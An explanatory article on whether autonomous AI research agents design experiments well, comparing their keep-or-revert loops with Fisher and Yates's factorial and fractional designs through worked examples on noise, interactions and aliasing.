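# Do autonomous research agents design experiments competently? A test against classical experimental design

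## What a research agent decides when it designs an experiment

Experimental design is the part of statistics that deals with planning experiments, including what to change, what to leave alone and how many measurements to take. Ronald Fisher developed much of its theory through agricultural trials in the 1920s and 1930s, and engineers, chemists and medical researchers have relied on it since. *Process Improvement*, a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, defines a design as a detailed plan made before the experiment begins. A well-chosen design yields the most information for a given amount of work.

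A research agent is a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) inside a program that lets it propose experiments, run them, read the results and choose the next ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if the system, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. A chatbot that writes an experiment script when a scientist asks for one falls outside that definition.

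The harness is the program around the model, together with its instructions. It passes the model's commands to the computer, controls which earlier results the model sees, and sets what the model may do and in what order. *TSFLab* (2026), which describes a workbench for forecasting research, treats an agent as a model plus a harness. A design decision can come from either one.

### The loop

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is an example small enough to run on one graphics processor. The agent's task is to train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes. It reads a human-written instruction file, then changes something in a single training script, which contains the network, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) and all the settings. After training the model, the agent reads one score, keeps the change if the score improved and discards it otherwise.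 Then it tries another change. The loop runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred in a night.

Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, left such an agent running for two days. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training, and these changes also made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Nobody picked the 700 experiments by hand. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), humans set up the search but likewise choose no trials while it runs.

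### Factors, runs and noise

A factor is anything the experimenter can set. In the training script, the learning rate (how large each adjustment to the weights is) and the number of layers in the network are both factors. A level is a value that a factor can take, such as 8 layers or 4. A run is one execution of the experiment with every factor at a chosen level. Here, each run is five minutes of training. The response is the outcome the experimenter measures. In Karpathy's setup, it is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of text that it did not train on, and lower is better.

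Two runs at the same settings rarely give the same response. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines the random draws, so a new seed gives a slightly different score. Noise is the variation in the response when no factor changes. If repeated runs of an unchanged script scatter by 0.004, a single run that scores 0.002 better after a change is very weak evidence that the change helped.

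*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that tunes aerospace control systems. The paper distinguishes the score of one training run at one seed from the average over seeds, and treats the average as the quantity that matters. Because the agent's loop uses scores from single runs, a separate audit retrains the winning configuration on fresh seeds and accepts the gain only if it exceeds the noise by a fixed margin.

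### Interaction

An interaction exists when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from document search. One switch in its search program sets whether the program counts how often a word occurs in a document (raw counts) or records only whether it occurs (binary counts). Another switch turns on damping, which makes the tenth occurrence of a word add less than the first. The response is a ranking score between 0 and 1, which is higher when relevant documents come near the top.

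| | Damping off | Damping on |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Binary counts | 0.544 | 0.544 |

Switching to binary counts raises the score by 0.160 with damping off but lowers it by 0.084 with damping on, so whether binary counts help depends on the damping setting. Once the program records only presence or absence, there is nothing left to damp, which is why the two scores in the bottom row are identical.

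Reversals like this one are common in the collection that Ning and colleagues built. In 24 of its 36 task conditions, at least one switch helps in one context and hurts in another, by more than 5% of the response range each way. These are small programs with on-off switches that the researchers selected, so the proportion may not carry over to the training of large models. But the reversals make it unsafe to assume that effects simply add up.

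### The decisions

An agent inside such a loop has to settle the following, whether or not it ever states them:

- Which factors to vary. An agent that can rewrite code has no fixed menu, and a factor that it never varies stays at its starting level with its effect unknown.
- How many factors to change at once. If a single factor changes between two runs, any difference beyond noise comes from that factor. Changing several together can extract more from each run, but only under a plan that allows the experimenter to separate their effects afterwards. Trying everything is rarely possible: four on-off factors have 16 combinations, six have 64, and twenty have more than a million.
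- At which levels. Levels that lie too close together produce a difference that noise swamps. Levels too far apart may skip over the best value, and two levels can never reveal a peak between them.
- How often to repeat a run. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts the cost of neglect bluntly: with too little repetition an experiment may be unable to tell rival hypotheses apart, however accurately the experimenter carries it out.
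- When to stop, either because the budget has run out or because more runs would not change the conclusion.
- What to conclude. "Keep this change" is a weaker claim than "this factor helps", which is in turn weaker than "this factor helps whatever the other settings are".

The decisions share one budget of runs. A night of a hundred runs can test a hundred changes once each or twenty changes five times each, so testing more changes means measuring each one less precisely. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) describes a similar problem for agents with a limited data budget: they must choose which hypothesis to test next, how to build the test, how many samples to use, and how to revise their conclusions when results conflict.

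Agents mostly make these choices run by run, whereas classical theory generally assumes a plan that is complete before the first observation. That difference alone is not a flaw. NIST's *What are the steps of DOE?* (design of experiments) recommends several small experiments over one big one, because each stage shows how to run the next. But each of those stages is itself a planned experiment, which involves much more than a single run followed by a verdict.

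### Learning what factors do, and finding a better setting

Whether a design is good depends on its purpose. NIST's *What are the objectives?* calls for deciding the purpose before choosing a design, and lists several possibilities, including comparing alternatives, screening many factors for the few that matter, maximizing a response, and fitting a precise equation. The two aims that matter most for judging research agents are learning what each factor does and finding a setting that scores better than the current one.

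The search program shows how an experiment can find the best setting but give a misleading picture of what a change does. An agent might start with raw counts and no damping, which scores 0.384. It turns damping on, scores 0.629 and keeps the change. It then tries binary counts, scores 0.544 and discards them. In three runs it has found the best of the four settings. But its log records binary counts only as harmful, so anyone who relied on it when working on a search program without damping would miss a gain of 0.160.

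Suppose an experimenter runs all four combinations and reports the average effect of each switch. Binary counts raise the score by about 0.04 on average, and damping raises it by about 0.12. Both averages are correct, but turning on both switches because their averages are positive gives a score of 0.544, while the best combination scores 0.629. Anyone who can see all four scores can avoid this mistake by choosing the highest, but with twenty factors nobody has the score for every combination, and the averages may be the only guide.

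Ning and colleagues measured how often a numerical method with no language model found the best setting but got the effects wrong. On 22 tasks with four on-off factors each, the method used results from 10 of the 16 combinations to predict the rest. It picked the exact best setting on 15 tasks, but on 13 of those, at least one of its predicted effects was wrong by more than a tenth of the task's response range. This criterion is harsh, because each task has 32 such effects and one error of that size is enough to fail. The method's estimates were still informative, averaging 0.61 on a scale where 1 means perfect knowledge of the effects and 0 means errors as large as the effects themselves. However, its success at picking the best setting was a poor guide to whether it had the effects right.

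The 700-experiment search has the same gap. Twenty changes applied together sped up training by 11%, a real improvement that is enough for someone who only wants faster training. But the result doesn't show which of the twenty produced the gain, whether some of them now do nothing, or whether any would help without the others. A researcher who wants to publish a finding about one technique needs those answers.

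Tuning factors one at a time also does not reliably find the best setting. NIST observes that many industrial processes have run at sub-optimal settings for years even though engineers had optimized each factor individually.

### Why skill at coding and analysis does not settle the question

NIST divides a designed experiment into seven steps, and carrying it out is one of them. Choosing objectives, factors and a design comes earlier. Language models write good code, but flawless code will run an uninformative experiment without raising an error.

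Liu and colleagues tested the skills separately. Their agents face a simulated population in which some variables influence an outcome, directly or through other variables. The variable names are random strings, so the model's prior knowledge of the world can't help. The agent can buy plain observations, or experiments that set chosen variables to chosen values in two random groups. It must identify the variables that affect the outcome directly and estimate the strength of each effect. This requires a controlled contrast, a comparison of two conditions that differ in one factor while the others stay fixed. Otherwise, a variable that affects the outcome only through another variable will look like a direct cause.

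Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model from Anthropic, named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers gave it controlled contrasts. It did so in 9 of 15 when they gave it experiments on the same cases that let the other variables vary. In a different test, they showed it the causal structure and left it to gather its own data on the size of each effect, and it ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 attempts.

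Those are small samples from one model, and the split between design and analysis is less clean than 14 out of 15 suggests. Controlled contrasts are designed to be easy to interpret. Across the thirteen models in the linear version of the simulation, in 80% of the episodes with stored observations, agents had already collected enough observations to identify the direct causes by statistical adjustment but failed to construct the estimate, which is a failure of analysis. The weakness in design is not universal either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without prompting and, in a comparison of ways to improve weaker models, named the right causes every time. The tests do establish that a model can interpret a good experiment and still not produce one, so a high score on coding or data analysis doesn't show whether it can design experiments competently.

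### Whose decision was it?

A log of an agent's experiments does not show which alternatives the harness had ruled out. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), which builds on Karpathy's loop, the harness locks the depth of the network, ends each search after 30 iterations and keeps a change only if the score improves. The agent therefore can't be faulted for never varying depth, but the model does decide how many of the remaining settings to change in each proposal. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop that runs one experiment at a time, on one hypothesis, because its designers thought parallel runs would make it harder to tell what each change caused. Someone reading only the log might attribute that choice to the model.

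Karpathy's five-minute limit on runs also influences the agent's choices indirectly. It makes runs comparable in compute time, but a deeper network takes longer per training step and so completes fewer steps. Comparing 8 layers with 4 therefore confounds depth with amount of training, and an agent may settle on small networks only because they complete more steps in five minutes.

Written instructions constrain an agent less than code does. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) ran three searches for a better way to combine economists' growth forecasts. The human fixed the instructions, the scoring program, the one editable file, the rough budget and the rule for keeping changes, and the agent chose what code to try. The instructions said not to combine the given method with others, but also encouraged more radical approaches if progress stalled. The searches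 moved away from the original method in different ways. All three improved the target score, but the method one of them produced did worse on later data than a simple average of the forecasts.

A restriction that doesn't mention experimental design can still change the design. When Liu and colleagues capped how much data an agent could buy in a single purchase, the share of episodes with at least one controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%, with the same model throughout. The cap in effect set the sample size, which the model would otherwise have chosen.

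## One factor at a time against factorial designs

The simplest way to study several factors is to start from a baseline and change a single factor in each run. Statisticians call this plan one factor at a time, or OFAT. Three on-off switches need four runs under this plan, one with every switch off and three with a single switch on. A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen levels, so three switches need eight runs.

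Statisticians have preferred factorial designs to OFAT for most purposes since the 1930s. For the same number of runs, a factorial design measures average effects more precisely, and it can detect interactions, which a plain OFAT plan can't. OFAT looks more careful because any difference beyond noise between a run and the baseline can have only one cause.

### Fisher's case for varying factors together

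In 1926 Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, published advice on field trials. His main rule was that "only one question should be asked at a time" (quoted in Speed, 1990, *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*). Fisher, whom Russell had hired in 1919, replied in the same journal in 1926.

Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, called this view "wholly mistaken". He granted that the effects of single factors, such as whether phosphate raises the yield, matter far more in practice than comparisons involving several factors. But he argued that a large experiment that varies many factors together is the efficient way to measure even those single effects. Speed points out that in 1926 Fisher could not have named one experiment that anyone had successfully designed and analysed on his principles. By 1935, many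 national agricultural organisations were using them.

Frank Yates, Fisher's colleague at Rothamsted, illustrated the problem with studying factors separately in *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935). He imagines two teams studying a crop that is new to a country. One team tests fertilizers on a single variety of the crop, and the other compares varieties at a standard dose of fertilizer. After three years the second team finds a better variety. The fertilizer results now apply to a variety that nobody will grow, and the varieties were compared at a dose that nobody will use. Each team can say that its conclusions probably carry over, but neither has the evidence that growing every variety at every dose would have provided.

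Separate trials can also miss a new variety's advantage. Yates notes that two varieties may yield about the same at customary doses, while one responds much better to heavy doses. An agent runs the same risk if it chooses a network architecture at a fixed learning rate and only then tunes the learning rate for that architecture.

Fisher's 1935 book, *The Design of Experiments*, added an argument about generality, which Walker (1938) restates in *Factorial Designs in Agricultural Experiments*. A conclusion has a "wider inductive basis" if the experimenter varied the other factors than if they stayed constant, however many times the runs were repeated. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives an example from computing. He simulated a scheduler that always runs the job closest to completion and compared it with one that takes jobs in order of arrival.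 The first scheduler cut the average completion time by 63% under light load and by 92% under heavy load. More runs at a single load would have made one of those numbers more precise but provided no information about the other.

### Main effects and interactions

In Yates's notation for two factors, A and B, each with a low and a high level, (1) is the response when both are low, a when only A is high, b when only B is high, and ab when both are high. Here ab is one measured response rather than a product.

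Raising A changes the response by a − (1) when B is low and by ab − b when B is high. These are the two conditional effects of A. The main effect is their average, and the interaction is their difference:

main effect of A = ½ [(a − (1)) + (ab − b)]

interaction of A and B = (ab − b) − (a − (1)) = ab − a − b + (1)

Swapping A and B gives the main effect of B and leaves the interaction unchanged. An OFAT experimenter who assumes that gains add up would add both gains to the baseline and predict a + b − (1) for the pair. The true response differs from this prediction by the interaction. Yates halves the interaction, which makes his estimates of it as precise as those of the main effects. Ning and colleagues use the full difference, as do the figures below.

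One trial in Yates's paper grew peas with and without nitrogen and potash. The total yields, each from six plots, were 317.3 pounds with neither, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. So nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it, giving a main effect of 33.7 and an interaction of −28.2. Despite its size, the interaction was within the noise, and Yates recommends relying on the average effect unless other trials consistently show the same pattern. He adds that if the interaction is real, an experimenter who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would make the serious mistake of concluding that nitrogen hardly matters.

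With more factors, each factor has one conditional effect for every combination of the others. If there are four on-off factors, each has eight conditional effects, and if there are twenty, each has more than 500,000. The main effect is the average of all of them, whereas an OFAT plan measures only the conditional effect at the baseline. The two can differ greatly. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, a program that finds heartbeats in a recording, the same option raises the score by 0.606 in one context and lowers it by 0.379 in another.

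Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose training takes 8 hours, and each of two changes alone cuts it to 4. If the changes work independently, each halves the time, and both together cut it to 2 hours. Adding the two savings predicts zero hours, so there is an interaction of 2 hours, but there is none on a logarithmic scale. Yates says statisticians adopt the additive rule provisionally, because it is convenient and usually fits agricultural data well. An interaction is a departure from that rule and does not by itself show that one factor physically influences the other.

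### Why factorial designs need fewer runs

Two fields at Rothamsted had shown the difference between the two approaches since 1852. On Broadbalk, the wheat field, the estimate of each mineral's effect mostly depended on a single pair of plots. On Hoosfield, the barley field, the experimenters applied mineral treatments in strips one way and nitrogen treatments in strips across them, so that every combination occurred. They could then use almost the whole field to compare potash with no potash, and use the same plots again to test superphosphate.

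The gain can be calculated from σ², the variance of a single run, which measures how much repeated runs scatter. The average of m runs has variance σ²/m, and the variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances.

In a two-level factorial with N runs, factor A is high in half of the runs and low in the other half, and the other factors are balanced across the two halves. The estimated main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 runs each:

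variance = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

The same N runs give the main effect of every other factor with the same variance.

An OFAT plan for k factors has k + 1 settings, the baseline and one for each change. If the experimenter runs each setting r times, every estimated effect is the difference between two averages of r runs, with variance 2σ²/r. To match the precision of a factorial with N runs, r must equal N/2, which brings the total to (k + 1)N/2 runs, or (k + 1)/2 times as many as the factorial. For three factors that is 16 runs against 8, and for seven factors OFAT needs four times as many runs as the factorial.

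OFAT needs fewer runs when the baseline is repeated more often than each change, because every comparison uses the baseline. Running the baseline six times and each of three changes three times reaches the same precision in 15 runs, which is still nearly twice the factorial's eight.

This comparison favours factorials most when interactions are small, because both plans then estimate the same thing. When interactions are large, the factorial estimates a factor's effect averaged over the settings of the other factors, while OFAT estimates its effect at the baseline. Someone who cares only about the baseline and won't assume that interactions are small should prefer OFAT. Eight OFAT runs (two at each of four settings) measure the effect at the baseline with variance σ², while eight factorial runs include only one direct comparison there, with variance 2σ². Yates concedes that the factorial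 loses accuracy in this case, but replies that an experimenter who discovers an interaction should feel lucky to have avoided a false conclusion.

The formulas also require that nothing else changes along with the factors. The strips on Hoosfield were in a fixed order, so if the soil grew steadily richer across the field, one nitrogen treatment would have looked better than another even if it wasn't. Experimenters now guard against this by assigning treatments to plots at random. The equivalent for computer experiments is to shuffle the order of runs, as Krishnamachari recommends, because heat and competition for a processor can change over a day. In Karpathy's five-minute runs, a busy processor completes fewer training steps, so a change that the agent tests during a busy hour will look worse than it is.

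### Four scores from a search program

The document search program in Ning and colleagues' benchmark provides real data for comparing the conclusions each plan leads to. It scores 0.384 with both switches off, 0.544 with binary counts alone, 0.629 with damping alone and 0.544 with both. The documents and the random seed are fixed, so a repeated run gives the same score. Without noise, efficiency doesn't matter, and the plans differ only in how they handle the interaction.

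From the baseline, binary counts gain 0.160 and damping gains 0.245. An OFAT experimenter who adds these gains predicts 0.789 for the pair, far above the true 0.544. The error is the interaction:

0.544 − 0.544 − 0.629 + 0.384 = −0.245

An experimenter who picks the best of the three OFAT runs gets damping alone, which happens to be the right answer. The natural next step, combining everything that helped, gives a wrong one.

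The result of a keep-or-revert loop, the kind Karpathy's agent follows, depends on the order of the trials. A loop that tries damping first reaches the best score, 0.629, but one that tries binary counts first stops at 0.544. Adding damping at that point doesn't change the score, so the loop rejects it. No other single change improves the score either, although a better setting is two changes away. A loop that kept ties would accept damping, and could then turn binary counts off and reach 0.629.

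Main effects alone favour turning both switches on. Their exact values are

binary counts: ½ (0.160 − 0.085) = 0.0375

damping: ½ (0.245 + 0) = 0.1225

A model that adds the two switches' separate effects to the overall average predicts 0.605 with both switches on and 0.568 with damping alone, which is the wrong order.

| Plan | Runs | Setting it recommends | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFAT, then combine whatever helped | 3 | Both on | 0.544 |
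| Keep-or-revert, damping first | 3 | Damping alone | 0.629 |
| Keep-or-revert, binary counts first | 3 | Binary counts alone | 0.544 |
| Factorial, main effects only | 4 | Both on | 0.544 |
| Factorial with the interaction | 4 | Damping alone | 0.629 |

Only the design in the last row reliably finds the best setting and also shows why the others fail, and it needs one extra run. Reading the code would have made even that run unnecessary, because it shows that the two settings with binary counts must score the same. Ning and colleagues call such settings equivalent, and one of their numerical methods measures only one from each group. A research agent that can read the program it is testing will often have this shortcut, which Fisher's field trials lacked for most factors.

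### Running only some of the combinations

A full factorial design with ten on-off factors has 1,024 runs. A fractional factorial design uses a subset of those runs, and the choice of subset determines which effects the experimenter can still tell apart.

A full factorial design for three factors, A, B and C, each coded −1 (low) or +1 (high), has eight runs. A half fraction uses four of them. A and B take all four combinations, and C equals their product, C = AB, so C is high when A and B match and low when they differ. In Yates's notation, the four runs are a, b, c and abc.

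With only four runs, the design can't separate each main effect from the interaction of the other two factors, a problem statisticians call aliasing. The estimated main effect of C compares the runs where A and B match with the runs where they differ, and so does the estimated interaction of A and B. The estimate for C is therefore the main effect of C plus half the interaction of A and B. Likewise, the estimate for A includes half the interaction of B and C, and the estimate for B includes half the interaction of A and C.

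The search program shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an agent adds a third switch that does nothing at all, and tests it with this half fraction:

| A: binary counts | B: damping | C: useless switch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | + | 0.384 |
| + | − | − | 0.544 |
| − | + | − | 0.629 |
| + | + | + | 0.544 |

The average score is 0.464 with C high and 0.5865 with C low, so the useless switch appears to lower the score by 0.1225, as much as damping raises it on average. This apparent effect comes entirely from the interaction and equals half its value of −0.245. Running the other four combinations would correct the mistake, because the useless switch appears to raise the score by 0.1225 there, and the two estimates average to zero.

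The resolution of a fractional design describes how much it mixes effects. In the half fraction above, the product ABC equals +1 in every run. That product has three letters, so the design has resolution III, and main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. With four factors in eight runs and D = ABC, the constant product has four letters, so the design has resolution IV. Main effects are then not aliased with two-factor interactions, although some of those interactions are aliased with one another. Five factors in 16 runs with E = ABCD give resolution V, where no main effect or two-factor interaction is aliased with another. Only interactions among three or more factors can then distort them. Yates thought high-order interactions were usually absent or small compared with the noise, so resolution V is often nearly as informative as a full factorial.

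Yates uses a weighing problem to show how much precision an experimenter can gain when there are no interactions. Seven light objects are to be weighed on a scale that also needs a zero correction. The obvious method uses eight weighings, one for each object and one with the scale empty. His alternative also uses eight, but weighs the objects in groups so that each is on the scale four times. Every other object appears twice in the four weighings that include a given object and twice in the four that don't, so subtracting one average from the other leaves only the given object's weight. The variance is a quarter of what the obvious method gives, in line with the (k + 1)/2 formula for seven factors. The method works because weights add up, with no interactions between objects. Yates warns that cases where interactions are certainly negligible are "rather rare", and he would use such designs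 mainly for preliminary surveys of many factors.

Plackett-Burman designs, which date from 1946, serve the same purpose. They exist for most practical run counts that are multiples of four, and a 12-run design can screen up to 11 factors. In that design, each estimated main effect also contains a fraction of every interaction between two other factors. Box, in *Articles and Reports by George E.P. Box*, recommends such designs and fractional factorials for the start of an investigation, when the experimenter suspects that large improvements are available and simple effects are likely to dominate. Later stages may need models with curvature, which require more than two levels per factor.

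A larger fraction can measure interactions too. The industrial statistician Cuthbert Daniel calculated that it takes at least 64 runs to estimate a main effect as large as the noise to within 50%. The formula above gives the same result. With 64 runs, the variance is 4σ²/64, so the standard error is σ/4 and a 95% interval extends about σ/2 either way. Daniel recommends using the 64 runs to test a quarter of the 256 combinations of eight factors, rather than a single factor. This gives all eight main effects with the same precision as 64 runs on one factor, and all 28 two-factor interactions as well. He considered 64 a minimum, partly because chemists and plant engineers often underestimate their noise by half. If the true noise is twice the estimate, the same precision takes four times as many runs.

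An agent that runs a hundred experiments in a night has enough runs for this design. If repeated runs of its training script have a standard deviation of 0.004, then 64 runs would estimate the effect of each of eight changes with a standard error of 0.001, and a real gain of 0.002 would be just about detectable. Testing the changes one at a time, with one run for each and one for the baseline, would estimate each effect with a standard error of about 0.006.

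### What factorial designs cost

Each added on-off factor doubles the number of runs in a full factorial. A fractional factorial needs fewer runs, but it relies on the assumption that certain interactions are small, and the results may not reveal when that assumption is false. In the half fraction with the useless switch, the experimenter could not have detected the problem from the four scores.

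Some combinations may also be impossible. A large network and a large batch of training examples might each fit in memory but not together, and a high learning rate that works with one optimizer may make training collapse with another. Dropping the failed runs upsets the balance that the simple formulas rely on. Ning and colleagues avoid this problem by building tasks in which every combination is valid, but real research code does not guarantee this. Yates had similar trouble with crops and animals. Losing part of one block affected the results for a whole set of combinations, and he advised against very complex designs where such losses were likely.

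Factorials can also be harder to run under uniform conditions. The statistician John Wishart objected in 1934 that testing many combinations requires a larger area of land, where the soil varies more, and that the extra noise might cancel the gain. Yates answered with a rough estimate for three fertilizers at three levels each on 54 plots. Even if three separate small trials had half the noise variance per plot, the combined experiment would still be 50% more efficient for main effects, because each average uses three times as many plots. His figures came from English farms and may not hold for computing clusters, but the same trade-off arises if a larger experiment has to spread across different machines.

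Factorial experiments also take skill to lay out and analyse. Yates later wrote a manual, *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*, for experimenters who already accepted the advantages of factorials but had difficulty with both tasks.

A factorial design fixes all its runs before any result is known, so some runs may test combinations that the first few results would have shown to be poor. This can be wasteful if the experimenter only wants a better setting. For that purpose, an OFAT plan that keeps each improvement as it goes is in theory the better choice under some conditions, including low noise and a small budget.

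## Keeping what works: the loop most agents follow

In an adaptive OFAT plan, the experimenter keeps each improvement and makes the next change from there, rather than returning to the original baseline. Karpathy's agent follows nearly this plan, as do many later research agents.

### One pass through the loop

In Karpathy's setup, the agent edits the training script, while the scoring code stays fixed throughout the search. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) adapts the loop to recordings of Quran recitation and spells out each step:

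1. Edit the solution file to try one idea.
2. Save the new version before finding out whether it works.
3. Run the fixed scoring program and log the result.
4. Keep the new version if the score improved, and otherwise restore the previous one.
5. Stop after 30 experiments or one hour, or when about 15 experiments have brought no improvement.

The loop is adaptive OFAT if every edit changes exactly one factor. Suppose an agent starts with switches A, B and C all off. It turns on A, the score improves, and it leaves A on. It then turns on B, the score gets worse, and it turns B off again. Finally, it tries C with A on and B off. This takes four runs, and each decision compares two settings that differ in one switch.

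Karpathy's instructions to users don't guarantee this. He calls everything in the training script "fair game", including the architecture, optimizer and batch size, and doesn't limit an edit to one of these. An agent that changes depth and learning rate together and keeps the result only if it scores better is still hill climbing, but the score measures only the combined effect of the two changes. Agents also invent new factors as they go, whereas a textbook OFAT plan works through a fixed list.

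*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) documents a loop that tries to make a financial research agent cheaper to run. Each round changes one thing and measures the cost of answering 18 questions:

| Round | Change | Cost | Ratio to current version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | $31.79 | | |
| 1 | Cheaper model for retrieval | $13.90 | 0.437 | Keep |
| 2 | Advice to batch work by document, in a tool description | $13.85 | 0.996 | Revert |
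| 3 | The same advice, in the main instructions | $11.73 | 0.843 | Keep |
| 4 | Advice to chain arithmetic steps | $11.24 | 0.958 | Revert |

The 16% saving in round 3 is a conditional effect, measured with the cheaper model already in place. The table doesn't show what the same advice would have saved with the original model. Each decision also depends on a single run, and the paper says of this rule that "it filters changes, it does not prove them". The paper therefore compares the final version with the original on new questions, running each version three times.

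### A rule that designers impose

Many harnesses require single changes, usually so that researchers can tell what caused each gain. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, tells agents to change exactly one thing per experiment. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026), Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra describe a system that invents algorithms for a hard logic problem, and their prompt specifies "ONE small, principled modification to baseline". In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Aon Safdar and Mohamed Saadeldin's agent starts every pass from a single-variable hypothesis. It tested about a hundred in ten weeks while designing an image-recognition network. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) extends Karpathy's loop to robot navigation with eleven parallel searches, in which each experiment changes one aspect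 of a named earlier configuration.

Other harnesses enforce the rule of changing one thing at a time. *Pro2 Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a reviewer that inspects each code change before the run and sends it back if it alters more than one variable. The reviewer sensibly allows changes that have to go together, such as a new type of network and a new learning rate, since a new network may fail because of the old learning rate rather than its design. *ADMET-EvO* (2026), an agent for predicting the properties of molecules, can edit any one of the input features, the model or the data, but must leave the other two unchanged.

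What counts as one change varies a lot. A single model change in *ADMET-EvO* can cover several factors, namely the type of model, its optimization and its regularization (measures against overfitting). The best-ranked algorithm from Zhang and colleagues includes a new mechanism that multiplies five terms. When the researchers disabled the terms one at a time, only three were essential for solving the largest problems. Testing one modification per experiment therefore does not guarantee that every part of the modification is useful.

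These systems are not a random sample, so they can't show what share of research agents work under such a rule. Where the rule applies, the system's designer chose the single changes. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) notes more generally that the fixed cycles of research harnesses make it hard to separate what the harness contributes from what the agent can do.

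### What models do with more freedom

Harnesses that let the agent choose how much to change at once give better evidence of what models prefer. Yitao Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, let Claude Opus 4.6 propose whole new configurations for several machine-learning problems. In one, the agent adapted a small language model to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Its first proposal raised the learning rate, changed the schedule for lowering it, and enlarged the part of the model being trained. The second changed at least four settings at once. All three independent runs made much the same two proposals.

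Those bundles were reasonable. One of the settings multiplies the effective learning rate, so when the agent raised it, it also strengthened the regularization to compensate. A loop that tested each part separately might have rejected them all. But because the parts were tested together, nobody knows which were necessary. Li reports that when OpenAI's Codex made the decisions on another task, it tended to change many parameters at once, which obscured which changes helped.

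*The Agentic Researcher* justifies its one-change rule by agents' similar tendency to combine a successful change with a new idea in the next experiment. This is a problem only if they compare the result with the old baseline. In a keep-or-revert loop, the successful change is already part of the baseline, so the next run still isolates the new idea.

Agents sometimes adopt the rule themselves. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that can rewrite the rules of its own search. On one task, it responded to a run of results by requiring exactly one change per candidate. On another, after a seven-line edit improved the score by 35%, it allowed a larger change confined to one subsystem. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a model's preference for small or large changes depends on what has recently worked.

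Safdar and Saadeldin tried to separate their agent's own habits from those imposed by the harness. Without prompting, the agent almost always followed a success with an ablation, an experiment that removes or isolates a component to measure its contribution. But it never returned to an abandoned line of work, and after a bold idea failed, it made only cautious proposals for a while, even when the harness allowed another bold one. They attribute most of the greediness to the harness, which could store only one current best version, and the caution to the model. They based this division on their judgement of one long run, not on a controlled comparison.

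### The same habit in people

Changing one thing at a time was standard advice long before anyone automated it, as Russell's rule for field trials shows. Researchers write the harnesses, and their instructions reflect what they consider good practice.

Their own comparisons don't always meet this standard. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) classifies the differences between conditions in published comparisons of coding agents. One example compares Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Codex CLI running GPT-5, so both the harness and the model differ. If a paper attributes the difference in results to the harness, the model is classified as confounded. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* also compares Claude Code with Codex. It fixes the hardware, data and scoring program, but the two agents ran on different days, a confound that the paper acknowledges.

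None of this shows whether agents are more or less disciplined than people. Testing that would require human researchers to work on the same problem with the same budget. Safdar and Saadeldin lack such a comparison, and they name it as the gap most likely to change their conclusions if filled.

### When adaptive OFAT is the better plan

Cuthbert Daniel took the habit seriously in *One-at-a-Time Plans* (1973). Some scientists like to change one factor at a time because they can react to each result immediately. Daniel reasoned that if they have learned a lot this way, the effects they study must be at least three or four times as large as the random error of a run.

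Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A Role for "One-Factor-at-a-Time" Experimentation in Parameter Design*, tested the idea on 66 responses from 27 published full factorial experiments. Because the result of every combination was known, they could simulate what a shorter plan would have found. They compared adaptive OFAT with resolution III fractions, which need about as many runs. Adaptive OFAT produced the larger improvement on average when noise was small or interactions were strong. Frey and Wang (2006), in *Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation and Expected Value of Improvement*, proved related results for a model in which the effects are random. In that model, adaptive OFAT captures a large fraction of the possible improvement unless noise is large compared with the main effects, and it beats resolution III designs unless interactions are small compared with the main effects.

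A short calculation shows how noise affects the loop. Suppose that flipping a switch changes the true score by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that the noise in each run has standard deviation σ. The agent keeps the change if the measured score improves. The expected gain from one such decision is

τ² / √(2π(τ² + 2σ²))

The term 2σ² appears because both runs in the comparison are noisy. Without noise, the gain is about 0.40τ. It falls to 94% of that when σ is a quarter of τ, and to 58% when they are equal. An eight-run factorial without interactions follows the same formula with σ²/2 in place of 2σ², so when σ and τ are equal its gain is still 82% of the noiseless value.

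Interactions have the opposite effect. In the four-run fraction for three switches, aliasing adds half an interaction to each estimated main effect. Suppose there is no noise and these halves are typically as large as the main effects. An experimenter who sets each switch by its estimated main effect then gains only 71% of what the same main effects would yield without interactions. The loop compares actual scores at the current settings, so it can exploit an interaction that the agent has not identified. Under the same assumptions, its first two steps gain 36% more than the fraction gains from all three switches.

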